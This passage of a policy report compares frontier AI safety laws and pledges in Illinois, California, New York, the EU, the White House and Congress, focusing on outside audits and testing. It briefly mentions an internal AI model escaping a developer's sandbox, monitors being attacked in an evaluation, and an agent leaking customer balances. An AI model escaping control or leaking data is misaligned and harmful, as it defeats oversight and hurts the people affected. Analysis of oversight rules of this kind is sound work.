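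The Act covers the risk of a catastrophe, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An agent that leaks account balances is far below this threshold.

From January 1, 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The last item comes close to requiring outside tests, but the Act sets no minimum standard for their number, length or methods.

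The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety and gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to query it would have to argue that access was necessary.

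Under the Act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but it's less clear whether a joint sales business like Accenture's with Anthropic would.

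Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer makes the redactions and must explain them as far as secrecy allows. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. State officials might therefore have trouble finding out if a redaction hid the auditor's main criticism.

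A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum first fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The largest developers would barely notice it and may worry more about bad publicity.

### Compliance audits and model tests

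The Act requires an audit only of compliance with its section on safety frameworks. The audit therefore doesn't cover the 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is in another section. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit too broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will spend two weeks trying to get each new model to help make a pathogen. The auditor can ask for the contract, the logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. If the biologists got only four days, the auditor should report a deviation. If they got two weeks but missed a jailbreak that a better team would have found, the developer has still complied. The developer would also comply by providing a single afternoon of testing, if that was all its framework promised.

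NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) supports the law but calls the audit relatively modest, because the audit doesn't evaluate a model's abilities or whether its safeguards are adequate. The report also points out that some of developers' promises are too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The Act may encourage such vagueness, since developers can be fined for breaking their promises and vague ones are hard to break. But it requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, so outsiders could at least see when a promise is weakened.

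A compliance audit can still catch serious failures, such as the filter gap that Anthropic overlooked for eleven months. If a developer promises a filter in its framework, an auditor who checks the logs against that promise has a reasonable chance of finding such a gap sooner.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares these two laws with Illinois's and finds that the three share most definitions and core duties. In each state, large developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

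Neither California nor New York requires an audit. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was removed during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Most New York developers that are large enough will need an audit anyway, because they are likely to offer the same models in Illinois. Illinois's audit reports will also be public, so a bank in New York can read them before choosing a model.

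### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the risks, but developers can do the evaluations themselves. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission start enforcing them with fines a year later.

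The EU's AI Office published the Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. The Code's main provision on outside testing, quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models in addition to the company's own evaluations.

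The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't secure any after reasonable efforts. The first exception makes sense for a small update to a model that outsiders have already tested, but it relies heavily on the developer's own comparison. The second could apply often because there are so few testers. If a developer offered testers only five days and nobody accepted, regulators would have to decide whether that offer counted as a reasonable effort.

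Evaluators under the Code should get adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with all three would have deeper access than any outside tester of GPT-5 had.

The Code is voluntary, but EU regulators will assume that a developer which follows it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers that don't sign have to prove compliance in other ways, which is likely to mean more paperwork and less certainty. Meta declined to sign in 2025. EU rules therefore let developers refuse an outside test but make refusing less convenient.

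### Pledges to the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
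2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Under the accord, the outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could do this by attacking the monitors, as METR did at Anthropic, or by reading documents about them. The accord doesn't require anyone to attack the model. In this respect it is weaker than a 2023 White House pledge, in which seven companies committed to security testing carried out "in part" by independent experts, as O'Brien and Miller reported.

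The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). It also had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to hold the first board committee meeting by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract, even if the audit took two years.

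CAISI has voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it evaluate their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of June 2, 2026, also created a voluntary scheme in which the government can review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch. In August, the administration announced that it had finished the framework for these reviews but didn't disclose its contents, Fortune (2026) reported.

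### Bills in Congress and a study in Virginia

In early December 2026, Congress had three main bills on advanced AI under consideration, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

The bills differ on who would do the testing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would both rely on IVOs, the licensed private bodies that Kalkar and colleagues propose. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal use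 as well as before release, which would cover internal models like the one that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in July. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Illinois would let developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law required outside audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

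Virginia's SB 384 directs state officials to evaluate whether an IVO system would be feasible and what effects it would have. It doesn't require AI companies to hire an IVO.

### Runtime guardrails

None of these laws or pledges requires the bank to put a guardrail around its agent. The three state laws apply to developers, and the EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers providers of models with systemic risk, not other companies that build AI systems with those models. The EU AI Act separately requires human oversight and protection against attacks for high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, but a customer-service agent would not normally count as high-risk.

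Developers don't have to use a particular kind of guardrail either. The state laws require them to describe how they reduce catastrophic risks, but they can choose filters, refusal training or limits on who can use the model. The EU Code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one example of a suitable safeguard. The White House accord's promise to monitor models in use comes closest to a commitment to runtime checks, but it is voluntary and doesn't specify that the checks must be able to block anything.

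In Illinois, however, a developer's promise can make a guardrail compulsory. From 2028, a developer could be fined for switching off its filter for requests about biological weapons if its framework commits it to filtering them. The bank can get similar protection if its contract with the developer specifies which filters must stay on and requires notice before any change.

### Should the law require outside testing?

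Supporters of a legal duty argue that a voluntary system depends too much on the people who run AI companies. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, compares AI with medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under government rules. The comparison is a good argument for official standards and a regulator that can refuse approval, but a weaker one for outside testers, because drug companies run many of their own trials.

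A law would also keep companies that volunteer for testing from falling behind those that don't. If an outside test takes four weeks and only one of three rivals agrees to it, that company loses four weeks to the other two. A law requiring the test would delay all three equally. This works only for companies the law can reach, and the Trump administration worries about falling behind foreign competitors. A rule covering every model sold in the US would only reduce this problem, since a foreign developer could still use an untested model at home.

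The need for a legal duty may also grow as models improve. AVERI wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Nat Purser of AVERI told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

Opponents can use the same difficulty to argue that a duty would come too early. NetChoice and two other technology trade groups opposed the Illinois bill because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that the law will create demand for auditors, and that the audit checks only compliance. This defends the Illinois law convincingly, but the last point wouldn't apply to a law that required outsiders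 to test the models themselves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the test setting. A compulsory test with a pass mark could lead developers to train their models to pass it, and could give customers more confidence than the science supports.

One compromise would be to require developers to give qualified outside testers access and a minimum testing period, and to publish the testers' findings, without setting a pass mark. Testers could then change their methods as the science improved. SecureBio would have had more than four days to test Astra, and nobody would have had to claim that a good score proved the model safe. But without a regulator that could act on the findings, a developer could publish unfavorable findings and release the model anyway.

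OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, and OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast. Those who share CDT's worry about regulatory capture can cite this support, but it doesn't show capture on its own. A company may support a rule that is also good for the public, and other parts of the industry fought the Illinois bill.

Illinois's revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost of an audit, but among the developers it covers, the burden is still lighter for larger ones. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earned $500 million and 0.01% for one that earned $10 billion. Both percentages are small, so the audit probably wouldn't keep out smaller competitors above the threshold. A law that required every developer to pay for such an audit would be much harder on small ones.

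A more serious worry is who sets the standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist yet for frontier AI, and the companies in the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish their own best practices. If auditors adopt those, the companies will have largely decided what it takes to pass an audit. Illinois could reduce this risk by publishing guidance on what an adequate audit involves, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests, although the guidance would not be binding.
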